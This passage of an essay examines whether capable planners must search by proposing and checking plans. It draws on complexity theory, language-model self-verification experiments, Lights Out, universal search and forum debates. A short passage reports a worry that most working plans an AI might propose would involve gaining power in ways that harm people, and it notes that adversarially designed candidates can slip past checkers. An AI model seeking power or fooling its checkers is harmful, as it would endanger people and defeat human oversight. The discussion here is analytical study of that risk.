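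This reply works fairly well for a planner that checks its own proposals, because the planner can discard any plan it finds hard to judge, though it may lose good plans that way. A dispatcher who accepts only schedules with half an hour to spare at every stop can judge them quickly, but on a busy day she may reject every schedule that would have worked.

The reply was that the halting example is about adversaries. A checker that has to work on every input is vulnerable if someone chooses inputs to get past it. Asking for another candidate does not help then, because a candidate designed to deceive will not look doubtful.

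The two sides also argued about everyday cases. According to the rejoinder, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The other side replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching faults. They added that reviewers can often confirm a security hole in a program when somebody else points it out, even if they could never have found it themselves. A third commenter objected that confirming reported faults one by one never shows that none are left. Checking the plan that had to work from every possible start is difficult for the same reason.

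Neither side had much data. One participant had looked at entries to a contest for C programs with hidden faults, and found that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. The other answered that the hard cases would mostly go unnoticed, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare.

#### The maker's advantage

Someone making a thing can keep to cases they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever they are given. Most websites don't let visitors enter raw HTML, the code used to write web pages, because harmful code is hard to recognise. They offer a simpler notation that makes harmless text easy to produce. In another of the commenters' examples, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to tell whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes. If the maker supplies the two primes,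 checking becomes easy, as it did for the auditor once the dispatcher wrote the round beside each stop.

The advantage depends on the maker's freedom to choose. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato take the program as given and compare finding true statements about it with checking a statement that someone supplies. This comparison lets them make precise the popular belief that finding is harder. A planner has only some of the maker's freedom. It can't choose the situation or the goal, but if several plans would work, it can pick one that it understands.

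The selection effect may also make the gap look more common than it is. Wei writes that anyone who has learned about the asymmetry will notice it everywhere. If Wentworth is right, that is partly because of which tasks people choose to set, measure and pay for. If Wei is right about training, the most capable planners will be those for problems whose solutions are easy to check, which makes them a poor guide to planning in general.

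### Choosing a refrigerator

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* extends Wentworth's argument from programs to consumer goods. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or sink, he would find flaws he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws, since they don't affect what people buy.

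In the comments, someone asked whether advanced AI would ever need to solve problems outside NP. One answer was that most real problems are outside it, such as choosing a refrigerator. The shopper wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values. Putting this problem in NP would require a test that some short proof can satisfy exactly when a given refrigerator is the best one, and nobody knows how to write that test. Even a perfect simulation of the shopper wouldn't supply it, because people's long-term values may differ both from what they say and from what they choose. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help either, because the shopper couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values.

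Another commenter agreed that the shopper can't verify the choice but thought "outside NP" was misleading, because a problem in complexity theory is a precisely defined computational task. Counting the assignments that satisfy a formula is such a task, and it can be done, slowly, by trying every assignment. Nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the best refrigerator. If a function quickly gave each refrigerator its correct score, the problem would be in P, because the shopper could score every model in the shop and buy the highest-scoring one.

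The second commenter describes the case better. Like the dispatcher with the flooded district, the shopper doesn't have a defined problem yet, so P ≠ NP doesn't support step 1 here, and the hardness results for formal planning don't count against it. The shopper can find candidates easily, because the shop has them on display, but lacks an evaluator.

Yet people do compare refrigerators by price, size and noise. Another reply in the same discussion explains why. A buyer has limited time to decide and wants something that will improve their life, so it matters little if a much longer search would have found a better model.

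### A plan to open a clinic

Long-term plans have some properties that anyone can check and some that nobody can. Suppose a charity wants to open a clinic in a town of 30,000 people within 18 months. It plans to lease an empty bank building, convert it into consulting rooms, hire two doctors and five nurses, and get a licence.

| Property of the plan | How someone could find out | When |
|---|---|---|
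| The costs listed come to no more than the grant | Add them up | In advance |
| The lease begins before the building work, and the inspection comes before the opening | Compare the dates | In advance |
| The drawings meet the licensing rules on room sizes and washbasins | Measure them against the rules | In advance |
| The builders will finish in six months | Look at similar conversions | Estimate only |
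| Two doctors will accept the salary on offer | Look at recent recruitment | Estimate only |
| Sixty patients a day will come | Survey the town and visit other clinics | Estimate only |
| The town will be healthier after five years | Compare its health records with those of similar towns | Afterwards, and only roughly |
| The money would not have done more good as a bus service to the nearest hospital | Nobody can run both plans in the same town | Never with certainty |

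The checks in the first three rows are as easy as stepping through a blocks-world plan. They can show that a plan is bad, but not that it is good.

The charity needs probabilities for the next three rows and has to guess them, whereas a formal planning problem includes them. If opening on time depends on ten independent things going right, each with a probability of 95%, the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the true figure for each is 85%, the chance falls to about 20%. Simulating the plan many times would reproduce either answer, depending on the figure assumed, but it cannot show which figure is correct.

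Waiting for the outcome is slow, and the outcome may be weak evidence of whether the plan was good. The refrigerator answer described a company whose product works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If the product fails, the worker who built one connector can't tell, even in hindsight, whether that connector caused the failure. Similarly, if few patients come to the clinic, the cause may be the site, the opening hours, the publicity or a mild winter.

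The charity could try to replace its estimates with exact checks by writing the whole plan in a formal language that states each action's preconditions and effects. A checker could then test the plan, but only against the written description, which may be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports results from Planetarium, a benchmark of how well language models write such descriptions in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. Most of the descriptions were grammatical, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

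*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) reports better results for a related task, in which a language model translates a plan into a form that a verification program can test. With GPT-5 as the translator, 95.89% of the verdicts on whether a plan was valid were correct, compared with about 52% with GPT-4o. But some of GPT-5's translations passed the test without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Someone still has to judge whether a translation is faithful, because the verification program can't check this.

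### Language models as checkers

Where no exact checker exists, a planner could use a learned one, such as a language model trained on many plans. Researchers test learned checkers mostly on problems where an exact checker or an expert can supply the right verdict.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, had GPT-4 check its own answers. They used the June 2023 version and four kinds of problem, with 100 instances of each:

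- Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring, where each point of a network gets one of a few colours and connected points may not match. This problem is NP-complete, and checking an answer takes one look at each connection.
- Blocks-world planning.
- The same blocks-world problems with the names disguised.

GPT-4 proposed an answer and then, in a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. If GPT-4 accepted the answer, the process stopped. Otherwise, the next prompt included the criticism and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers compared this with a single answer and with two set-ups that used an exact checker. In one, the checker's only feedback was that the answer was wrong. In the other, GPT-4 received the original prompt again each time, with no feedback.

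| Problem | Solved with one answer | Solved when GPT-4 checks itself | Solved with an exact checker and "wrong" as feedback | Solved with an exact checker and no feedback, 15 tries | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocks world | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
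| Disguised blocks world | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

Self-checking made the results worse in every domain except the ordinary blocks world. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers and then usually produced worse ones. It judged 72.4% of all proposed colourings correctly, whereas rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time.

So if P ≠ NP, step 1 is true of graph colouring, but it was false of GPT-4 doing graph colouring. Complexity theory compares the best possible methods for checking and for finding. A particular planner may not use the best method for either, and it can be bad at a check that takes a few lines of code. Stechly and colleagues suspect that language models partly retrieve answers resembling ones they have seen. If so, we can predict little about how well they will do from a problem's complexity.

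The exact checker helped on all four problems, and most of the benefit came from simply having a checker. More detailed feedback made a large difference only in the ordinary blocks world, where naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%. Using pure generate-and-test, with 25 tries and no feedback or ranking, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 72% of the blocks-world ones.

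#### Plans longer than those in training

Sarrof and colleagues studied why a transformer might learn to check short plans but fail on long ones. One of their domains involves putting coloured balls into bags. Under strict rules, an action can add a colour to a bag only if the colour is absent, and remove it only if it is present. A network can then check whether a bag contains red by subtracting the number of times red was removed from the number of times it was added. Under lenient rules, adding red to a bag that already has it changes nothing. After "add red, add red, remove red", the count is one, but the bag contains no red. The network must instead find the last action that affected red, and their theory predicts that a transformer trained on short plans will not learn to do this reliably for longer ones.

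The researchers trained small networks on plans of 11 to 100 actions, half of them valid, and tested them on plans of up to 200. With the number of objects held fixed, accuracy on plans of 181 to 200 actions was 99.3% under the strict rules and 63.5% under the lenient ones; guessing would give 50%. Another domain was a puzzle in which pressing a light in a grid switches it and its neighbours on or off. The networks did no better than guessing on this puzzle, even on plans as short as those in training. When the researchers rewrote the puzzle as 512 types of action, each specifying which lights were on beforehand, the networks checked plans almost perfectly.

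An exact checker can easily check plans in any of these versions, but for the trained networks, whether checking was easy depended on how the problem was written. In slides on the work, Sarrof and colleagues caution that their guarantees assume an idealised form of learning, and that extending the theory to making plans is not trivial. The results therefore don't show whether a transformer learns to check plans more easily than it learns to find them.

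#### Checking and solving with newer models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares checking with solving, using mathematical proofs. Proofs resemble plans in that one bad step can ruin everything after it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps and found 58% of the steps correct. Twenty-nine models then marked the same steps.

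GPT-5 was the best marker. Its success rates on correct and incorrect steps averaged 86.5%. GPT-4.1 averaged 56.2% and, judging by its published scores, passed about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones. The weaker models generally failed by accepting almost everything, whereas GPT-4 had rejected almost every colouring. The best markers also tended to be the best at solving hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that some ability to solve such problems may be necessary for checking them. If so, a planner that cannot find good plans for a kind of problem may also be unable to recognise them.

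On all but a few problems, each of the three authoring models judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers read this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model can match its solving score without catching a single error. If it gets six steps out of ten right and marks all ten as correct, six of its ten judgments are right. To beat its solving score, it only has to reject more bad steps than good ones. The result shows that these models can find some of their own mistakes, but it gives little indication of how much easier checking is, and it doesn't measure the effort involved.

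Better checking did take more effort. The open model gpt-oss-120B improved from 61.5 to 74.6 on a 100-point score when it reasoned longer about the proofs. For a smaller model in the same family, a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts barely helped.

In the most recent of these experiments, reported in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap for real share prices and basketball scores from years with moderate written coverage.

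This supports the idea that checking is often easier, but it does not support step 4. A model can name the cure for a disease without proposing cures and testing them, so a gap between recognising and recalling can exist without any search. Davidson and colleagues also found that a model trained on a new answer to replace an old one produced the new answer but still accepted both. A checker with this flaw might approve a clinic plan that sends the licence application to an office that has since closed.

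### Ranking with a weak or costly check

If checking is unreliable, a planner might seem to have no reason to rank plans. Usually it still has one, only weaker. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a simple model. Suppose the true quality of candidate plans follows a bell curve, and an evaluator's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, where 1 means a perfect evaluator and 0 a useless one. If the planner scores N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the plan it keeps will on average be better than a random candidate by

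ρ × M(N),

where M(N) is the average height of the best of N random draws, in standard deviations above the mean. For three candidates M is about 0.85, and for ten it is about 1.54. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 therefore delivers half the benefit of a perfect one. A simulation with 20,000 trials for each setting matched the formula closely, and with 4,096 candidates the weaker evaluator achieved 50.2% of the full gain. The formula assumes that nothing has steered the candidates towards the evaluator's mistakes, which is a separate danger.

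In the ordinary blocks world, GPT-4 accepted about 85% of the valid plans and 19% of the invalid ones, so its approval was evidence that a plan was valid. In graph colouring, it accepted 4% of the correct answers and 7% of the incorrect ones, so a planner would have done no better by preferring the answers it approved.

The best number of candidates to compare also depends on the effort of scoring them. If scoring each plan takes effort worth a tenth of a standard deviation of plan quality, a planner with a perfect evaluator does best to compare six candidates. If the evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with actual quality, the planner should compare three. At a correlation of 0.3, the effort of scoring even two candidates outweighs the gain, so the planner should adopt the first plan it comes up with.

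## What P ≠ NP says about the methods a solver must use

Step 2 is the inference that, because finding a plan is hard, no direct method leads to one. If P ≠ NP, it is hard to solve problems such as finding a blocks-world plan within a tight move limit. Whether this difficulty limits which methods a solver can use depends on what P ≠ NP implies about algorithms.

### A limit on every algorithm

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm that gives the right answer for every satisfiability formula can stay within a polynomial limit on its running time, such as 1,000 × n⁵ steps for a formula of size n. Whatever the limit, the algorithm exceeds it on infinitely many formulas. The conjecture covers algorithms that list assignments, ones that rearrange the formula and ones that nobody has thought of yet, and it has no bearing on how any of them work.

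Step 2 could mean that no *fast* direct method works on every formula. That is true if P ≠ NP, but then no fast generate-and-test method works on every formula either, so the same reasoning would rule out search as well as direct construction. Step 2 could also mean that there is no direct method at all, which is false because satisfiability has one.

The method removes one variable at a time. In the puzzle about parcels A, B and C, the first line requires A or B to go, and the third requires B or C to stay. So whatever happens to B, A goes or C stays. This new line replaces the two that mention B. Combining it with the fourth line, "A or C goes", shows that A goes whatever happens to C. The second line then requires C to go, and the third requires B to stay. For a longer formula, the solver picks a variable and pairs every line that can be satisfied by making it true with every line that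 can be satisfied by making it false. It keeps what follows from each pair and drops the lines that mention the variable. The method works for every formula without trying any assignments.

The drawback is that the number of lines can grow. With n variables there can be up to 3^n lines, because each variable can appear as true, appear as false or be absent, while trying every assignment takes up to 2^n tests. Researchers have proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that methods that combine lines in this way take more than polynomial time on some formulas. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson mentions this result in a 2006 blog post, *Reasons to believe*. Many satisfiability programs instead search, setting variables and backtracking when they get stuck, partly because the elimination method can fill a computer's memory. That is a sensible engineering reason to search, but it comes from experience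 with known algorithms, not from P ≠ NP.

Known algorithms can be a poor guide to what is possible. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls a dispute among Soviet mathematicians in the 1950s. Sergey Yablonsky believed he had proved that one problem required a nearly exhaustive search. Andrei Kolmogorov thought the claim baseless because the proof considered only one type of algorithm. Kolmogorov also challenged mathematicians to prove the universal belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires about n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster way. The school method multiplies two-digit numbers using four products of single digits, while Karatsuba's uses three products and some extra additions. Repeating the trick on the halves of longer numbers reduces the work to about n^1.585 steps. The forum author who could not imagine a network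 maximising a polynomial without search relied on the same sort of intuition about what algorithms can do.

In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that polynomial-time algorithms need not search at all. His example is deciding whether a network contains a *clique* of k points, all connected to one another. The obvious method tests groups of k points. Fortnow describes a strange alternative that writes the network as a table of 0s and 1s and lists the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that linear algebra derives from any square table. It answers yes if two eigenvalues at prime-numbered places in the list differ by more than 1/k. This method does not work, but a proof that P ≠ NP must rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including those like this one that never look at a group of points.

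A commenter replied that the halting proof also rules out infinitely many algorithms, yet is short. Another answered that the halting proof is easier because it doesn't have to deal with a time limit. As of June 2026, the conjecture that P ≠ NP was still open. Fortnow wrote that nobody had a viable approach to settling it, and that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime from people, machines or both together.

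### Lights Out

Sarrof and colleagues' networks could not learn to check the puzzle Lights Out in its usual form. The standard version has a 5×5 grid of lights, some of them on. Pressing a light switches it and its neighbours above, below, left and right, and the goal is to turn every light off. Berman, Borer and Hungerbühler point out in *Lights Out on graphs* (2019) that the order of presses makes no difference and that pressing a light twice is the same as not pressing it. A plan is therefore a set of lights to press, and there are 2^25 (33,554,432) such sets.

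Suppose all 25 lights are on. Each light then has to change an odd number of times. Let t1 to t5 stand for the five lights in the top row, with 1 for a light that the solver presses and 0 for one it leaves alone. Once the solver has settled the top row, the only other press that can change a given top-row light is the one directly below it. So the top row determines the second row, the first two rows determine the third, and so on down the board. This lets the solver write every press in terms of t1 to t5. The bottom lights have nothing below them to correct them, so they impose five conditions:

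- t2 + t3 + t5 is odd.
- t1 + t2 + t3 is even.
- t1 + t2 + t4 + t5 is even.
- t3 + t4 + t5 is even.
- t1 + t3 + t4 is odd.

If the solver adds the first condition to the fourth, t3 and t5 each appear twice and cancel, so t2 + t4 is odd. The solver must press exactly one of the second and fourth lights. The third condition then means that it must press exactly one of the first and fifth. If it presses the first and second, the first condition requires it to leave the third alone, and the rest of the board follows:

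| Row | Lights to press |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 5 |

These 15 presses turn off every light, and the solver found them without testing any set of presses. A computer can also solve the 25 equations for the whole board together in roughly 25³ steps, or about 16,000, by *Gaussian elimination*, which removes unknowns one by one as the solver did here.

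The other choices between the first and fifth lights and between the second and fourth also lead to solutions, making four in all. Boyles (2022), in *Most Clicks Problem in Lights Out*, explains that only one starting position in four is solvable on this board, and that each solvable position has exactly four solutions. When every light is on, all four take 15 presses, so a solver would gain nothing by comparing them. But if only the three lights in the top-left corner are on, the solutions take 1, 11, 11 and 17 presses, so a solver that stops at the first solution it constructs could use 17 presses instead of 1.

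To find the fewest presses, Boyles constructs every solution and takes the smallest. This is ranking, but on a 5×5 board it compares only 4 plans, not all 33 million, and it is needed only because the goal is to use the fewest presses. A 17×17 board has about 10^87 sets of presses, but each solvable position still has only four solutions. On a 3×3 board, even finding the fewest presses requires no comparison, because every position has exactly one solution.

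Lights can also form networks other than grids, and some of these have far too many solutions to list. Berman and colleagues prove that finding a solution with the fewest presses is NP-hard on general networks when a press changes only the neighbouring lights. Elimination still finds a solution quickly, so the hard part, as in the ordinary blocks world, is finding the shortest plan.

### A solver that can only ask the checker

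Now suppose the solver can't see the lights and doesn't know what the buttons do. It can enter a complete set of presses, and a bell rings if that set would turn every light off. The solver has no equations to write down, so it has to try sets one after another. In this setting, the argument that hard problems require proposing and testing does hold.

In general, let there be N possible plans, of which exactly one works and all are equally likely to be the right one. The checker answers yes or no to a complete plan, and the solver knows nothing else. Until it succeeds, every answer is no, and each no rules out only the plan it has just tried. Any strategy therefore amounts to a list of plans to try in order. The right plan is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the average number of queries is

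(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2,

or about N/2. No conventional computer can do better, however clever its program.

If K of the N plans work and the solver tries them in random order, it needs (N + 1)/(K + 1) tries on average to find one that does. With four solutions on the covered Lights Out board, that is about 6.7 million tries. A solver that can see the rules needs about 16,000 steps of arithmetic.

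This bound doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. A stronger result concerns *oracles*, procedures that an algorithm can call but not look inside. With some oracles, finding an input that produces a given output of an easily computed function takes exponential time. Levin attributes this result to Michael Dekhtiar (1969) and, independently, to Baker, Gill and Solovay. The proof does not carry over to ordinary satisfiability, because there the solver can read the formula.

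Few planners know as little as the solver with the bell. Someone trying unmarked keys in a lock does, and so does a program guessing a random password on a site that reports only success or failure. But the dispatcher has a table of driving times and the customers' time windows, and a STRIPS planner has a list of what every action requires and changes. GPT-4 was closer to the position of the solver with the bell when Stechly and colleagues gave it an exact checker and no feedback, but it had still read the problem. It solved most of the blocks-world problems within fifteen tries, whereas fifteen random plans would almost never solve one.

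A planner facing a new kind of problem can be closer to the position of someone trying unmarked keys. A chemist looking for a compound with an effect that nobody understands may have to test thousands. But chemists usually know which compounds resemble ones that have worked before, so some tests are more promising than others. And even the person with the keys tests candidates, as step 4 requires, without ranking them.

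### Running every program at once

Generate-and-test can do much better if it generates programs instead of plans. Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* states that every search problem with quickly checkable solutions has an algorithm that is as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor and some added time that grows polynomially with the input. He published the theorem in 1973 without indicating how to prove it, according to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011). The algorithm, now known as *universal search*, runs all possible programs in parallel, checks their outputs and stops at the first output that passes.

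A computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, so Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, divide the work into phases. In phase i, the computer runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of l bits gets 2^(i − l) steps. The number of steps therefore doubles with each new phase and halves with each additional bit of program length.

Suppose the fastest program for a task is 10 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, including the check. Universal search gives it enough time to finish in phase 20. The programs are written in a code that keeps the total for phase i to at most 2^i steps, so the first 20 phases together take at most about 2^21 steps, or 2,048 times as many as the program alone. On a larger instance the program might need a billion steps, but universal search would still take at most about 4,000 times as long. The factor depends on the program's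 length, not the size of the instance.

A useful program needs far more than ten bits. If the fastest program has 50 bits, the factor is about 10^15, and a job it could finish in a second would take tens of millions of years.

Generate-and-test over programs is sufficient, because universal search can match the best direct method up to a constant factor. Results about polynomial and exponential time therefore could never show that a solver must avoid search. But universal search does not show that generate-and-test is necessary, because the program that produces the solution may construct it directly. For Lights Out, one of the programs it tries carries out Gaussian elimination, and anyone who already has that program can run it alone.

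A comment on *Reasons to believe* mentions a known algorithm that would find satisfying assignments in polynomial time if P = NP. Universal search is such an algorithm, and it works by generate-and-test, though it runs forever if a formula has no satisfying assignment. If P ≠ NP, no method of any kind would find a satisfying assignment in polynomial time for every formula that has one. Settling the conjecture either way would therefore not tell us whether a particular solver searches.

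Schaul and Schmidhuber made the method practical by restricting it to two existing satisfiability programs. One is usually fast but never stops if the formula is unsatisfiable, and the other is slower but handles both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. They divided the computing time between the slower program and many random starts of the faster one. On 100 formulas with 250 variables, half of them unsatisfiable, the combination never took more than three times as long as the better of the two programs. They also mention a relative of universal search that reuses programs from earlier problems. Like GenePlan, it searched over programs and produced a method for a whole family of puzzles, in this case the Tower of Hanoi.

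Levin suspects that people search in roughly this way. Humans evolved to jump about in trees, yet they prove theorems and predict new particles, so he infers that they must have efficient guessing methods that work on almost any problem. For universal search to be practical in a brain, useful ideas would need extremely short descriptions in the brain's language, because each extra bit doubles the search time. He thinks brains may have such a language, since people largely agree about what is neat or cumbersome, but he calls this just a feeling. If he is right, step 4 is true of people facing new problems. However, his evidence is mostly that people succeed, and he grants that their successes are the collective work of many minds drawing on a huge number of papers. Such people might get far by adapting methods others have already found.

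### Building a solution from yes-or-no answers

A checker tests complete plans. Suppose a solver can instead test whether an unfinished solution can be completed. It can then set a formula's variables one at a time without ever producing a complete candidate that fails.

For the parcels, the first question is whether any loading satisfies the four lines, and the second is whether one does with A on the van. Both answers are yes, so A goes on the van. The third question is whether B can go with A, and the answer is no, so B stays behind. The fourth is whether C can go with A, and the answer is yes. These four questions give the loading A and C. A formula with 1,000 variables takes at most 1,001 questions.

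The dispatcher could plan her van's route the same way. She would ask whether any order of stops that begins with the first customer on her list meets every window. If not, she would ask about the second customer, and so on until she got a yes. Then she would fix that stop and move on to the next position. She would need fewer than 200 questions to order all 20 stops.

She could even find the order that brings the driver back earliest. She would ask whether some order gets him back by two o'clock, then ask the same about one or three o'clock, depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten questions are enough to find the earliest possible return to the minute within a 17-hour range. She would then build an order that meets this deadline. That order maximises her score over all possible orders, but she has never scored two orders and compared them.

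But each answer may be as hard to get as the plan itself. Deciding whether a partial assignment can be completed is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time procedure can answer every such question. A solver could still answer them all without proposing complete assignments by using the method that removes one variable at a time, though this would sometimes be very slow.

### Typical cases and good-enough answers

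P ≠ NP concerns how solving time grows on the hardest inputs as input size increases without limit. It doesn't limit how fast a program can solve any finite set of inputs, since the program could store their answers. An algorithm could be fast on every delivery-scheduling problem a firm will ever face and still take exponential time on unusual ones. No one has shown that P ≠ NP would make NP-complete problems hard on average.

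*Reasons to believe* describes the best satisfiability programs of 2006 as surprisingly good on some kinds of formula and hopeless on others, such as those that encode factoring large numbers. The post also notes that every fast algorithm known for a problem in NP depends on some special structure in that problem. This favours step 2, because a planner that meets a new kind of problem may not know of any such structure, and then it has no direct method to apply. But without known structure it also has little to guide a search, and blind search through every order of 20 stops is useless to the dispatcher. A planner that copes with large new problems therefore has to learn something about their structure, whether it searches or uses a direct method.

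*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay arguing that hardness results do not keep artificial intelligence weak, lists further ways around such results. A solver can specialise in the inputs it actually gets, or use a random method that occasionally fails. Another way is to change the problem. A warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor so that robots don't need to navigate as people do, and the dispatcher can ask a few customers to accept wider time windows.

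Often the most useful concession is to accept a plan that is nearly the best. Suppose that the customers have no time windows, that each trip takes equally long in both directions, and that driving straight to a stop never takes longer than going by way of another. The dispatcher can then build a short round like this:

1. She links the depot and the stops by repeatedly adding the quickest trip that joins two groups not yet connected, until everything is connected. The result is a tree, with branches but no loops.
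2. She sends the driver around the tree and lets him skip any stop he has already visited.

This round takes at most twice as long as the shortest one. Removing one trip from the shortest round leaves every stop connected. The tree is the quickest way to connect all the stops, so it takes no longer than the shortest round. Going around the tree uses each link twice, and skipping stops already visited never adds time. The dispatcher compares single trips to build the tree but never compares two complete rounds.

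Programs can get much closer to the optimum than that. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, they have solved travelling-salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. They relied heavily on search, which included comparing a great many tours with slightly altered versions. A firm with thousands of vans may find the last few per cent worth that effort, while a dispatcher with one van and 20 parcels may accept the first route that gets the driver home by six.

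## Counting arguments from the number of possible plans

According to step 3, a planner cannot look up its plan because there are too many possible problems and too many possible plans. This claim combines two counting arguments. The first is that good plans are such a tiny fraction of all plans that something must search for them. The second is that there are too many situations to store a response to each, so a planner must work out what to do when the need arises.

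### One good plan in ten billion

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post by Raemon, gives the argument about plans in a lightly fictionalised conversation with Wentworth. Wentworth's character imagines asking an AI system for 100 plans to cure cancer. He says the space of plans is exponentially large and most plans don't work, but he thinks many people expect half of the 100 to be reasonable. His main worry is that most plans that do work involve gaining power in ways that harm people. A commenter concluded that, for tasks like this, most programs anyone can imagine would have to search through actions and evaluate their consequences, as chess programs do.

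Another commenter asked why it matters whether 1% of plans are good or 0.00000001%. If a fraction f of plans are good, narrowing all plans down to the good ones takes log₂(1/f) bits, one for each halving. That is about 7 bits if one plan in 100 is good and about 33 if one in 10^10 is. The commenter saw no difference in kind between the two cases. Anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones could train a network to imitate those judgments, and then train a planner by trial and error to produce plans that the network classifies as good.

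The reply asked how this would work if judging one plan took ten hours of thought. At one good plan in 10^10, the judge would need about 11 million years on average to come across the first. (The reply said 100,000 years, because it took the odds to be one in 10^8.)

The two sides assumed different things about what a failed plan reveals. Suppose a lock has ten dials with ten digits each, and one of its 10^10 settings opens it. If nothing happens until all ten dials are right, a thief needs about five billion tries on average, because each failed try rules out only one setting. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs to try at most 100 digits. Both locks require about 33 bits of selection, so we can't work out how much searching the thief has to do from the number of bits alone.

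The optimistic commenter had in mind problems where feedback shows whether an attempt is getting closer. In an earlier experiment, a system had learned to do a backflip from people's judgments about which of two attempts looked more like one. With only "backflip" or "not a backflip" as feedback, it would have had little to learn from at first. A judge can also point out which part of a plan is bad. The other side gave the example of reversing a hash function, which scrambles data so thoroughly that a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. They also doubted that anyone could turn a Go program that loses 99.999% of its games into a strong one just by selecting its good games, since it loses for reasons built into how it plays. The optimist then claimed only that, for most of the problems machine learning deals with, people who can recognise good answers can also find them. Even on this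 view, the selection happens during training, and the trained planner may not compare any plans.

The count also assumes that the planner is equally likely to produce any plan. GPT-4's plans were far from random, since its first answer solved 40% of the blocks-world problems. At that rate, a checker has to supply only log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3, bits of selection. The planner's training and its processing of the problem supply the rest before it produces a complete candidate.

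The fraction of good plans also depends on how one describes the plans. Suppose the dispatcher's software represents a route as any list of 20 stops, with repeats allowed. Only one in 43 million of the 20^20 possible lists visits every customer. Good routes are therefore about 25 bits rarer than in a format that allows only complete rounds, though the deliveries are the same. One of Raemon's commenters pointed out that if there are infinitely many plans, "most plans" has no meaning until someone decides how much weight to give each. Another noted that most plans to cure cancer look very different if a plan is a mixture of chemicals to inject than if it is a program to run on a server.

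The rarity of good plans does matter if the checker makes mistakes. In another commenter's example, the checker wrongly passes one bad plan in a million. With 100 bad plans for each good one, about 10,000 good plans pass for each bad one. With 10^50 bad plans for each good one, 10^44 bad plans pass for each good one. The optimist suggested checking twice and combining sources of information. Nine independent checks of this quality would be enough even in the second case, but the commenter replied that real checks are not independent, so a plan that fools one may well fool the others.

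### A route through ten layers of towns

A planner may not need to examine many complete plans, even if each has its own score and only one is the best. Suppose a driver has to cross a country with ten rows of ten towns, starting in the first row, ending in the last, and passing through one town of his choice in each. There are 10^10 possible routes, so picking out the quickest takes the same 33 bits. But there are only 900 roads, because each of the nine gaps between neighbouring rows has 10 × 10 roads.

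*Dynamic programming* finds the quickest route by solving small problems and reusing the answers. Let T(k, x) be the shortest time needed to reach town x in row k. It is 0 in the first row. After that,

T(k, x) = the smallest value of T(k − 1, y) + d(y, x), over the ten towns y in the row before,

where d(y, x) is the driving time from y to x. Suppose the driver can reach one town in the second row in 50 minutes and another in 65, and the roads from them to a town in the third row take 40 and 20 minutes. Going by the first town takes 90 minutes and going by the second takes 85. The planner keeps the 85-minute way and drops the other. This is safe because the rest of the journey takes the same time whichever way the driver came. That one comparison rules out 10^7 complete routes, one for each way of continuing through the last seven rows.

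The planner finds the quickest of all 10^10 routes by doing one addition for each of the 900 roads. It examines only 100 complete routes, the ten ways into each of the ten final towns. Adding another row multiplies the number of routes by ten but adds only 100 roads.

The method works because the time for each road does not depend on how the driver reached it. If each route's total time were unrelated to those of similar routes, the planner would have to look at every route.

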